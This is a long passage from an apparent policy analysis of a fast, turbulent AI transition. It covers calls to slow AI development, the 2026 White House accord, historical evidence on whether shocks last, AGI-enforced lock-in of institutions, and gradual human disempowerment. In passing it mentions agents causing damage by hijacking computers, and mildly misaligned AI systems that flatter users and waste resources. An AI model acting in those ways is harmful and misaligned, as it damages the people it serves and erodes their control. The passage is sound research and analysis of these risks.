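The restraint was small, though. If AI systems' time horizons double every four months, a six-week delay leaves the horizon on any later date about a fifth shorter than it would otherwise be. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Many of their employees wanted them to go further. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that some thought the most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

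### The calls to slow down

Warnings had been building since July, when economists signed an open letter about a coming economic transformation and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to set standards for testing the most advanced models. By mid-August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. However, no formal agreement prevented AI companies from trying to get ahead of their competitors.

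Amodei argued for something more formal on 12 September. He changed his mind because AI was beginning to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what badly controlled agents could do. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so the evaluators could see whether companies followed their safety rules during training. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with other governments, including China's. Amodei thinks even one or two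 extra years before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

The evaluators would reveal how much safety each company had chosen, which might let rivals trust an agreement to be careful. The race model cannot represent this, because the information in it concerns only capability. In the model, that information usually makes teams more reckless, so the evaluators would need to avoid telling each company how far ahead the others were.

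Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and made the narrower suggestion that companies could keep new abilities from the public. This would give society more time to prepare for new products, but it would do nothing about accidents inside the companies, where most of the year's incidents began.

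*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles to acting on the agreed principle, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

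### The White House accord

The American government chose a voluntary scheme. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that asks each company to check its safety by monitoring its models during training and use, having an internal team make sure the monitoring works, hiring an outside auditor, and having an independent board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

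SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some deadlines for the accord when they met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. They agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

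This is progress towards routine oversight, but nothing in the accord limits how fast anyone may develop AI. In the race model's terms, the accord tries to raise *s* without removing each team's reason to lower it. An auditor could make cheating more visible, but the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring a bad report.

The administration also set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. If it meets that deadline, the report will appear around the start of February.

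### Proposals for a binding law

By 30 November the companies were asking for more than promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. It proposes a federal law requiring companies to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. The law would also require audits and embedded evaluators, and let the government block a dangerous training run or release. On the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

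Amodei's most unusual proposal is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. If each generation takes 120 days to develop, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 210 days and cut the number of generations per year from about three to fewer than two. If AI later shortened development to 30 days, the wait would cut the number from twelve to three. No matter how fast development became, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. The rule would therefore slow progress most when AI was speeding up its own development most, but it would not limit how much better each generation could be. Regulators would also have to decide when a series of small updates counts as a new model.

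Critics disagree about what is wrong with such plans. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry set its own pace, especially at the urging of Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The company has since raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history. Karpf's objection is a good reason to give the decision to public authorities, but it does not show that the present pace is safe.

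The White House adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed cost of complying and small ones cannot. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, has similarly warned about rules that protect big companies from competition, while also investigating several of those companies. In the race model, such rules would usually reduce the danger of accidents, because fewer teams would compete. But they would leave control of AI in fewer hands, which makes AI-enabled coups easier. Rules that applied only above a certain level of capability would spare most small firms, but safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous once anyone can download and alter them.

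Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects from the opposite side. Anthropic says that competing at the frontier while behaving responsibly pushes its rivals to behave responsibly too. Zvi replies that it also pushes them to build superintelligence sooner, and he considers Anthropic's standards far too low to justify that. A company in second place could also set a good example. Ya Libnan noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, so these critics had none to judge.

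### When a slowdown gives time to adapt

Slowing AI development lowers *c*, the rate at which existing arrangements become obsolete, but it reduces turbulence only if institutions use the time. Engineers can repair a faulty test environment in days, so an eleven-day pause was useful to OpenAI. Laws, treaties and other arrangements take longer to revise. If a country's institutions can revise 30 of them a year, a complete halt of six weeks gives them time to revise three or four. Company pauses can make AI safer without giving the rest of society much time to prepare.

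A slower pace helps most when people know what needs repair. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, which are meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and the White House said it was no immediate and widespread threat, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. If later models improved the attack, each month of delay would give people more time to check the standards and replace any that were too weak.

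A pause can also delay change and then release it suddenly. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the hardware available for running AI grows two and a half times a year. If companies stopped training for a year while chip factories kept working, the first models after the pause could run on two and a half times as much hardware. Unless institutions had prepared during the pause, they might face a year's worth of change within a few months. A steady limit on the rate of progress would avoid this jump but would be harder to enforce than a ban on training.

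### When uneven restraint makes things worse

If only one company slows down, it may lose some of its lead. Suppose its advantage in the race model falls from 0.6 to 0.2 because its rivals keep working. With public information and an enmity of 1, the level of safety it can maintain without falling behind also drops from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%. The pause may have made its current system safer, but the company then faces a closer race. If every company slows equally, the gaps between them stay the same and this problem does not arise.

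The same reasoning leads Amodei to insist that a slowdown must not let China overtake the democracies. He wants tighter limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against the theft and copying of models. These measures could preserve the American lead, but they may also increase enmity, and the level of safety a leader can maintain is its lead divided by enmity. With invented numbers, if export controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, that level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Enmity would probably rise, given the hostile reaction in Global Times.

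How much the United States could safely slow down depends on the size of its lead over China, and observers disagree about how large that lead is. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the West's position, while McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A slowdown that let China draw level would also bring the dangers that come with shifts in power between states.

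### Fast progress and stability

Delay harms people even if everybody slows together. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom and colleagues take such losses seriously, since superintelligence might allow people to live far longer. Their aim of expeditious progress has two parts, eventually reaching safe superintelligence and bringing its benefits to people soon. Slowing down means fewer people benefit soon, but it may make reaching safe superintelligence more likely. How someone weighs the two depends on how much they care about people alive today.

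About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. If advanced AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean the deaths of about 0.75% of the people now alive. Someone who cared only about those people should still accept the delay if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept it for a much smaller reduction, while a selfish person with a 10% chance of dying that year would want a reduction of about ten points. Nobody can say with much confidence how far a year's delay would lower the risk, but by this calculation a fairly small reduction could justify it.

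Bostrom and colleagues also want governments to be able to make decisions quickly enough to keep pace with AI, including decisions on constitutional changes and global rules. Their alternative is a capacity to slow AI down so that ordinary deliberation can work. Emergency powers that let a government rewrite its constitution in a month would help an aspiring dictator. A power to slow AI leaves more time for debate, but legislators, inspectors and foreign governments have to set it up before they need it. If they wait until AI is changing faster than they can respond, they will have to set it up without enough time to deliberate.

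## How a rough transition could leave permanent effects

Most upheavals end, and the next generation rebuilds. In the elections that Funke and colleagues studied, even the swing to the far right after banking crises had largely faded within ten years. Anyone who claims that turbulence would worsen the long-run outcome, even if humanity avoided catastrophe, therefore has to explain why the damage would last.

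In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to people who hoped to influence the distant future, Garfinkel (2018) doubted that anyone had explained how a rough transition to advanced AI could have permanent effects. He thought AI might well unsettle relations between great powers or damage domestic institutions, but that too little research existed to take this for granted. He added that even a great deal of instability might no longer matter after several generations. He was not convinced that a war of middling size by historical standards would have a big long-term effect, though he admitted that this was a somewhat callous way to think about war.

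He also argued that people can live through a period that transforms the world without having any control over the result. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw industrialisation could hardly have known how to make today's world better.

Two years later, he described some exceptions in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview for 80,000 Hours. He said that a war between great powers is more likely to do permanent damage now that they have nuclear weapons. One could also argue that working democracies and steady growth are rarer and more fragile than they look, so they might not soon return in a good form if a crisis broke them.

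### Bombed cities in Japan and Vietnam

The best evidence that shocks fade comes from places that suffered extreme destruction. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) studied 303 Japanese cities before and after the American bombing in the Second World War. The bombing destroyed about half of the built-up area in the median targeted city. Other cities escaped for reasons that had little to do with their economic prospects. Kyoto was spared for its historical importance, and Sapporo was out of range. Chance also played a part, as Nagasaki was hit only because clouds hid the primary target.

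Davis and Weinstein asked what fraction *ρ* of a shock to a city's share of the national population remained after the recovery period. They regressed growth after the war on growth during it, so the coefficient should be *ρ* − 1, which is 0 if the damage was permanent and −1 if the city recovered completely. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they used only the part of wartime growth that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per person.

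The coefficient for growth from 1947 to 1960 was −1.05, which implies full recovery. Adjusting for each city's prewar growth rate changes it to −0.76, so about a quarter of the loss remained in 1960. By 1965 the adjusted coefficient was −1.03, so the cities had fully recovered. Government rebuilding money explains little of this recovery. The four most heavily destroyed cities grew by between 55% and 96%, and the money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

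The bombed cities' populations may have recovered simply because refugees returned. In cities with casualties, the bombs killed only 1% of residents on average, and far more people fled. But Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their earlier growth trends, even though the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's.

Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that even Hiroshima's internal layout recovered within five years of the atomic bombing. They attribute this to the advantages of being near other people and businesses. However, their model also has an equilibrium in which a different layout emerges, so recovery may depend partly on people expecting it.

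Vietnam was a harder test because it was much poorer than Japan. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) compared 584 districts, a tenth of which received about 70% of the bombs, rockets and other munitions. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. Since the Americans may have bombed richer or poorer places more heavily, Miguel and Roland used each district's distance from the 17th parallel. Foreign governments had set this line as the border between North and South Vietnam in 1954, and the heaviest bombing was near it.

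Heavily bombed districts in Vietnam were somewhat poorer in the early 1990s but then grew faster. Miguel and Roland found no robust harm to consumption, poverty, literacy, electricity supply or population density as of 2002. Extra state investment in the early 1980s seems to have helped. An earlier version of the study, *The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2006), concluded only that local recovery can be rapid "under certain conditions".

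Both studies compare places within one country, so they cannot detect harm that a war does to the whole country. Miguel and Roland think Vietnam might be much richer today if the war had not happened. Income per person in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, but they call the idea speculative because Vietnam and Thailand differ in many other ways. A city's population can also grow back while the people who survived the war remain worse off.

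### The slave trade and mistrust

*The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), by the economist Nathan Nunn, found much longer-lasting damage. Nunn combined shipping records with documents about enslaved people's origins to estimate how many people traders took from each of 52 African countries between 1400 and 1900. The countries that lost the most people for their size tended to be the poorest in 2000.

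Nunn's evidence suggests that slave traders took the most people from areas that were more densely populated and probably more prosperous, not from places that were already poor. The relationship between slave exports and later poverty also held when Nunn used only the differences in exports that came from countries' distances to the overseas slave markets.

In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon proposed one reason the effects persisted. As the trade went on, people tricked or sold their neighbours and even their relatives, so it was dangerous to trust anyone. In surveys of more than 20,000 people in 17 countries, members of ethnic groups that had lost more people to the trade trusted their relatives, neighbours and local councils less. Ancestry had a larger effect than where people now lived, which suggests that families had passed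 mistrust down for over a century.

Studies like these face a statistical problem that the economist Morgan Kelly described in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so two traits can appear strongly correlated even when they are unrelated. Even if Nunn's results survive this criticism, five or ten chaotic years of AI development might change people's habits much less than the slave trade did, because the slave trade rewarded betrayal for centuries.

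### Destroyed capital and changed institutions

A standard model of economic growth, which Miguel and Roland use, explains why bombing and slave trading could have such different effects. A district's output is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*),

where *K* is capital such as buildings and machines, *L* is labour, and *A* measures how productively people use both. Institutions and trust affect *A*. Suppose *α* is one third. If bombs destroy half the capital, income falls by 21% at first. Capital is then scarce, each new machine adds a lot of output, and investment restores the old income. If worse institutions lower *A* by 10%, income falls by only 10% at first. But people then invest less, and income settles about 15% below its old level for as long as the institutions stay bad. The smaller shock does more harm in the long run.

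The model has exceptions. People who have lost nearly everything may be too poor to save and invest, so even the loss of capital could keep them poor permanently. Vietnam was a likely place for such a poverty trap, so its recovery is evidence against this exception. War can also improve institutions, for example by breaking the power of groups that block reform.

Germany's experience fits the distinction fairly well. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, bombed cities in West Germany recovered much like those in Japan, but those in East Germany did not. The two had been bombed similarly but had different political and economic systems afterwards. Central planning can't be the whole explanation, because Vietnam also had it until the late 1980s.

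Physical damage can last if its source remains. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) finds that the legacy of the American bombing of Laos has hindered growth and the structural transformation of its economy. Many of the bombs never exploded and still make farmland dangerous. In Japan, by contrast, the locations of bombed cities were as useful after the bombing as before.

A turbulent AI transition would do more lasting harm by changing who makes the rules or whom people can trust than by destroying data centres. For example, a month-long power cut might be forgotten in ten years even if it ruined thousands of firms, but a law passed during it might still be in force.

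### Critical junctures and the settlement of 1945

In political science, a critical juncture is a short period in which choices have unusually lasting effects. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen refined the idea in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007). In their account, the usual constraints on decision-makers loosen, so their choices are much more likely to affect the outcome. The effects must also last much longer than the juncture. They add that a juncture can end without any change, as when reformers have a real chance and fail to take it.

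The end of the Second World War is a good example. Governments began detailed talks on the United Nations in August 1944 and signed its Charter ten months later, in June 1945. The Charter remains in force 81 years later. Its five permanent Security Council seats still go to the main victors, and India, now the most populous country, has none. Changing this would require the consent of two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the countries that benefit most can block any reform.

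But the fixed exchange rates that governments agreed on in 1944 lasted only until the early 1970s, and the League of Nations, founded after the First World War, failed to prevent the Second and dissolved in 1946. Historians usually identify critical junctures after they know which decisions endured, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often a crisis has lasting effects. They do show that a settlement, whether good or bad, can outlive everyone who made it.

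*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that at ten times the historical pace, the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the group that became the European Union would all have formed in less than eight months. Governments would have had to commit to each before seeing how any of the others worked.

### Whether governments give emergency powers back

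The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that states do not fully give up the powers they gain in emergencies. In both world wars and the Depression, the US government took on new tasks. It dropped some of them afterwards but ended up larger and more powerful than it would otherwise have been. Higgs calls this a ratchet. New agencies and the people who benefit from them resist cuts, and the public gets used to what the government now does.

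Governments can also use old powers for new purposes. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the war against Germany. President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in peacetime, in March 1933, to close every bank in the country. In 1943, the government began requiring employers to deduct income tax from most Americans' wages to help pay for World War II, and the requirement remains in place.

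The evidence from government spending is less clear. US federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but was back to about 11% by 1948. It then grew again with the Korean War, which was a new crisis and not a lasting effect of the Second World War. Sweden built one of the world's largest welfare states after staying out of both world wars. In *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?* (2009), the economist Tyler Cowen offers a rival explanation for the growth of government: railways, telephones and better record-keeping made large governments feasible.

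Higgs's answer on spending is fair, because a government's budget doesn't measure its authority. A government can close the banks while spending little. But nobody can observe how powerful a government would have become without the crisis, and some emergency measures last because they work. Federal deposit insurance, for example, dates from 1933, and few Americans want to abolish it.

Both explanations could apply to AI. A turbulent transition would give governments reasons to take emergency powers, and AI would make it cheaper to keep them. Wartime censorship used to require thousands of clerks, and the government wanted to send them home when the war ended. An AI system that reads everyone's messages would cost little to leave running.

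### AGI-based institutions

Even Higgs's ratchet does not make changes permanent. Garfinkel observed that states seem to have a half-life. Ancient Egypt was powerful for thousands of years, yet its culture has little influence now. In the 2018 talk, he thought the best examples of lock-in were probably choices about major religions, and that even these offered little guidance on what anyone should want to lock in. He did not expect irreversible decisions about AI soon. But he later acknowledged that once people had stepped back from running things, values written into software might be much harder to change than traditional institutions.

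*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, develops this idea in detail. By their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was unpredictable before then, but only a much smaller set of outcomes has a real chance afterwards. The feature need not stay constant. A victory that gave one country permanent control could lock in that country's influence even if its laws kept changing.

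Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, summarises how a world government could use AGI to preserve a constitution. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, and would make police and military machines obey the AGI in any dispute. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original to check whether they still had the same goals.

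Human institutions change over time because officials die, their successors reinterpret the rules, and soldiers may refuse to enforce them. Copies of software, however, can stay identical for as long as somebody maintains them. Two countries could use such software to make a treaty binding if each could verify what the other's machines would do. This would also solve the commitment problem that makes shifts of power so dangerous.

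The scheme depends on first giving an AGI exactly the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. A perfect copy could also fail to give clear answers about situations its makers never imagined.

### Other ways to make power last

Rulers who never died could keep their values in power without relying on successors to share them. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the army and police with copies. A biological cure for ageing could have a similar effect. But a ruler who lived for a thousand years might change their mind many times, and a ruling group of immortals could still quarrel.

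People might also choose the values of those who come after them. AI systems will probably outnumber humans, and their makers will be able to choose the systems' goals. MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship might not need secret police, since its subjects would sincerely support it. Even without a dictator, a society that designed its successors to share its morals could prevent the disagreement that has helped earlier generations correct their parents' mistakes.

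Adults may become able to alter themselves just as precisely. A religious zealot could choose never to doubt again, or social pressure could push ordinary people to make their political loyalties unshakeable. A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a LessWrong summary of MacAskill's ideas, objected that designed beings and self-modification should make the world less stable. This seems right while many groups are free to experiment, because values could change faster than ever, but it is less convincing once one group decides which changes everyone else may make.

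MacAskill's remaining mechanisms would remove the outside events that have destabilised past rulers. If civilisation eventually discovers nearly everything it can, new inventions will stop redistributing power. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes and natural disasters, and a single world power would have no foreign rivals. However, AI would speed up invention long before there was nothing left to invent, so rulers would first have to survive the most disruptive period in history. MacAskill also thinks people who become dictators are unusually likely to be cruel.

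Finally, several powers could each last indefinitely if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Past defensive advantages, such as those from castles and trenches, were temporary. MacAskill suggests that space might be different because distant star systems could be very hard to conquer. Whoever claimed them first might keep them, and he thinks the first claims could come soon after AI begins to transform industry.

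### How temporary power could become permanent

A regime would not need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that can stay in power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty. Turbulence could give a regime its first ten years. Leaders who fear AI-designed weapons or persuasive new ideologies would have a good reason to introduce mass surveillance, which would also protect their own position.

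Whether a regime reaches escape velocity depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. Suppose it has a 10% chance of falling in its first 10 years, another 10% chance in the next 20, another in the next 40, and so on, with each period twice as long as the last. Its chance of surviving ten periods, which total 10,230 years, is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and over enough periods the chance approaches zero. If the risk instead halves from one period to the next, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of lasting forever is about 81%. Many past leaders extended their rule, but none had a risk of losing power that kept falling like this.

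Lock-in remains the least certain part of the argument. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, conceded the same about his own case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, calling his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". The only detailed support he could link to was a set of informal notes by Riedel. The later paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman is much more thorough, but it shows only that institutions capable of lock-in are possible given the right technology, not that anyone will build them.

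MacAskill also questions the assumption that only extinction has permanent effects. If humans died out, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop a civilisation on Earth, and about as likely as not that aliens would settle this part of space. If both chances were 50% and independent, there would be only a 25% chance that the region stayed empty. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect which civilisation lives here. Anyone who prefers humans to aliens, or to AI systems that have overthrown us, is already judging which civilisations are better. It would be odd to deny that they can also judge between a dictatorship and a democracy.

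MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, but the transition's long-run effects could be important even if the true share is much smaller. If there is even a 5% chance that the AI transition makes some institutions permanent, its effects could matter more than those of a war whose traces vanish in a century.

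### Two settlements after the same war

Whether a rough transition has permanent effects depends heavily on lock-in, as a hypothetical case shows. AI agents launch a cyberattack that blacks out cities in two rival alliances, the North and the South. Each alliance blames the other, and the North defeats the South in a six-week war.

In one version, Northern officers write the peace terms in ten days. Only the North may train advanced AI, its systems will run the South's police and power grid, and an emergency council will govern until order returns. The terms do not specify who decides when order has returned, and they include no procedure for changing them. In the other version, the North agrees to an 18-month conference that includes the South and neutral countries. The participants place the most powerful systems on both sides under joint inspection, share some of the income from AI, and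 agree to review every clause after ten years.

Without lock-in technology, neither settlement lasts. The South resents the officers' terms and evades them, the officers retire, and their successors tire of the expense. Similarly, Germany openly rejected the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its army in 1935, less than sixteen years after signing it. The negotiated settlement probably lasts longer, but after a few reviews it no longer looks much like the original.

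Suppose the world is worth 0.3 a year under the officers' terms, 0.6 under the negotiated terms, and 0.5 after either settlement collapses. Suppose also that both settlements have a half-life of 100 years, which favours neither. With lock-in technology, a settlement that survives its first twenty years has a 50% chance of becoming permanent. The table shows the average value over 10,000 years.

| | Officers' terms | Negotiated terms | Difference |
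|---|---|---|---|
| Without lock-in technology | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.004 |
| With lock-in technology | 0.411 | 0.544 | 0.133 |

Garfinkel is right about the first row, where the choice of settlement matters greatly to people alive at the time but hardly affects the average over 10,000 years. The technology makes the same choice about thirty times as important.

Lock-in is dangerous even after a good settlement. If free people would eventually have reached a world worth 0.7, fixing the negotiated terms forever loses 0.1 of value every year. A negotiated settlement is safest if it provides for review and nobody can remove that provision, including governments that later find it inconvenient.

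Haste and dictation by a victor can occur separately, and neither guarantees a bad result. In February 1946, American occupation officials drafted a new constitution for Japan in about a week. It took effect the next year, and Japan became a rich and stable democracy, going more than 75 years without amending it. But the officials were unusually well-meaning, and the Japanese could have changed the text later. People subject to automated enforcement would depend much more on the first draft being good.

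Negotiating after the war might also be too slow. At ten times the normal pace of progress, an 18-month conference would span 15 years' worth of new technology, and the systems that delegates had agreed to inspect might already be obsolete. The North would also have less reason to compromise as its lead grew. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only if people start work on them before AI progress accelerates, while no country can yet be sure it will dictate the terms.

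## When disruption helps and a smooth transition harms

A calm transition is not always better than a disorderly one, although a settlement that people have time to negotiate is usually better than one that officers dictate in ten days. Bostrom and colleagues say that it is desirable, "other things equal", to minimise turbulence or manage it well. But whatever makes a transition calmer may also change who holds power, who notices a danger, and whether anyone can still correct a mistake.

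### Losing influence without a crisis

The invented country that handed its offices and armed forces to machines over fifteen years had a calm transition and lost control of its future. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that gradual disempowerment of this kind could happen in the real world. People would lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as each stopped depending on them, even if AI never seized anything. The core of the argument, according to *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, is that social systems serve human interests mostly because humans are useful to them, so they can be expected to serve those interests less once human thinking is no longer useful.

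The process might start in companies. A firm that lets AI set prices and write contracts undercuts one that waits for human approval, so managers who object lose business. States come to need fewer taxpayers and soldiers, as in Carvalho's scenario. Culture changes too. Until now, an ideology that made its followers stop working or having children tended to disappear with them. If machines do the work and write most of what people read, such an ideology could spread. Each change makes the others easier, for instance when AI companies use their growing wealth to lobby for looser rules.

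People can gradually lose influence without anyone planning it, and no single step gives them an obvious reason to revolt. Calm could then make the outcome worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people resist only when they lose more than 10% of their remaining influence in a year. If they lose 5% a year, they never resist, and after 45 years they have about 10% of their original influence. If they lose 20% in the first year, they protest, the handover stops, and they keep 80%.

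Having little influence is not yet a catastrophe if people can still regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence from 0 to 1 and separately considers how likely a loss is to be permanent. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a parliament that lets AI draft every law is in much less danger if its members and staff could still draft laws themselves.

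*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how officials could lose that ability. When institutions chase whatever is attracting attention, human deliberation seems too slow compared with a fast algorithm. Officials delegate more, their skills decline, and eventually nobody can effectively challenge the system's decisions. The paper calls this the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment, which seems too strong, since competition between firms could have the same result without any public outrage. But it suggests that turbulence and gradual disempowerment can occur together, because a government facing one emergency after another has a strong reason to let machines decide.

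### Who would end up with the power

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, gives reasons to doubt that all humans would lose power. If AI does all the work, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax away more than half. People with money would still choose which culture to pay for. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. With truthful AI advisers, they would see their own loss of power coming, and they are few enough to make a deal.

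According to the notes, power is therefore likely to end up with a small elite unless the AI systems are misaligned and pursue the wrong goals. Their guess is that scenarios in which every human loses power despite well-aligned AI are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

This is fairly persuasive about the people at the top, but it offers little comfort to the majority, who own little capital.

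The notes also include an attempt at the strongest version of the opposing argument. In it, about twenty AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and they gain an advantage by using AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. People who let these systems waste resources on pointless projects get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify the waste. Most customers prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. A sensible minority invests carefully, but its share of the economy keeps shrinking. This scenario requires the misalignment to stay mild for years, even though millions of very capable AI systems could be working to fix it. The notes describe it as plausible but not convincing.

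They also suggest that people can leave this problem until later. People may not notice a coup or an AI takeover until it is too late to stop, whereas a slow decline gives them time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. But that time is useful only while people still have the leverage that Carvalho expects them to lose, so if they wait until the decline is obvious, they may no longer be able to respond effectively.

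### Whether the decline would stay calm

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks organised resistance would probably interrupt the decline. On this reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the process up but leave out feedback that would slow it down.

People react to what they believe a technology does, even if the evidence shows otherwise. If the public blames AI for layoffs, the political effect is much the same even when a bad business decision was the real cause. AI now threatens skilled professionals too, who may be better at organising than weavers or farm labourers were. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to restrict the use of AI, and other opponents have staged hunger strikes or tried to corrupt AI companies' training data. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists",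 whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", whom it has displaced.

Countries would also respond differently. The European Union's social protections might reduce the harm from job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party could control both the use of AI and the public debate about it. Jedlička therefore thinks a single worldwide slide is unlikely.

In the extreme case, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", people expect superhuman AI and react so strongly that they redirect its development before it exists. If many people believe that AI will take over, their reaction could prevent the takeover.

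If Jedlička is right, the earlier calculation is wrong to assume that people resist in response to the loss in a single year. They might respond to their total loss, or to losses they expect. If they resist once they have lost a quarter of their influence, a decline of 5% a year leads them to resist in the sixth year.

But a revolt might fail. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop the machines for long, and the army put down the Swing riots. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently, and that the world might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. The historical parallels show that people often resist disruptive technology, but Jedlička does not estimate how likely they are to succeed against AI.

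The critique makes a permanently calm decline less plausible, but it does not show that the decline would be safe. Much would depend on timing. An early strike is more likely to succeed than a late uprising against automated police, and it would cause less turbulence.

### What disruption can improve

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that interest groups accumulate in countries that stay stable for a long time. These groups obstruct reforms and new technology to protect their members. In the earlier notation, long stability slowly lowers *a*, the rate at which institutions adapt. Olson thought West Germany and Japan grew so fast after 1945 partly because dictatorship and defeat had destroyed such groups, while Britain still had them. However, countries also grow quickly when they rebuild lost capital, so it is hard to isolate the effect of interest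 groups. Olson expected the benefit only after a country had regained a free and stable order.

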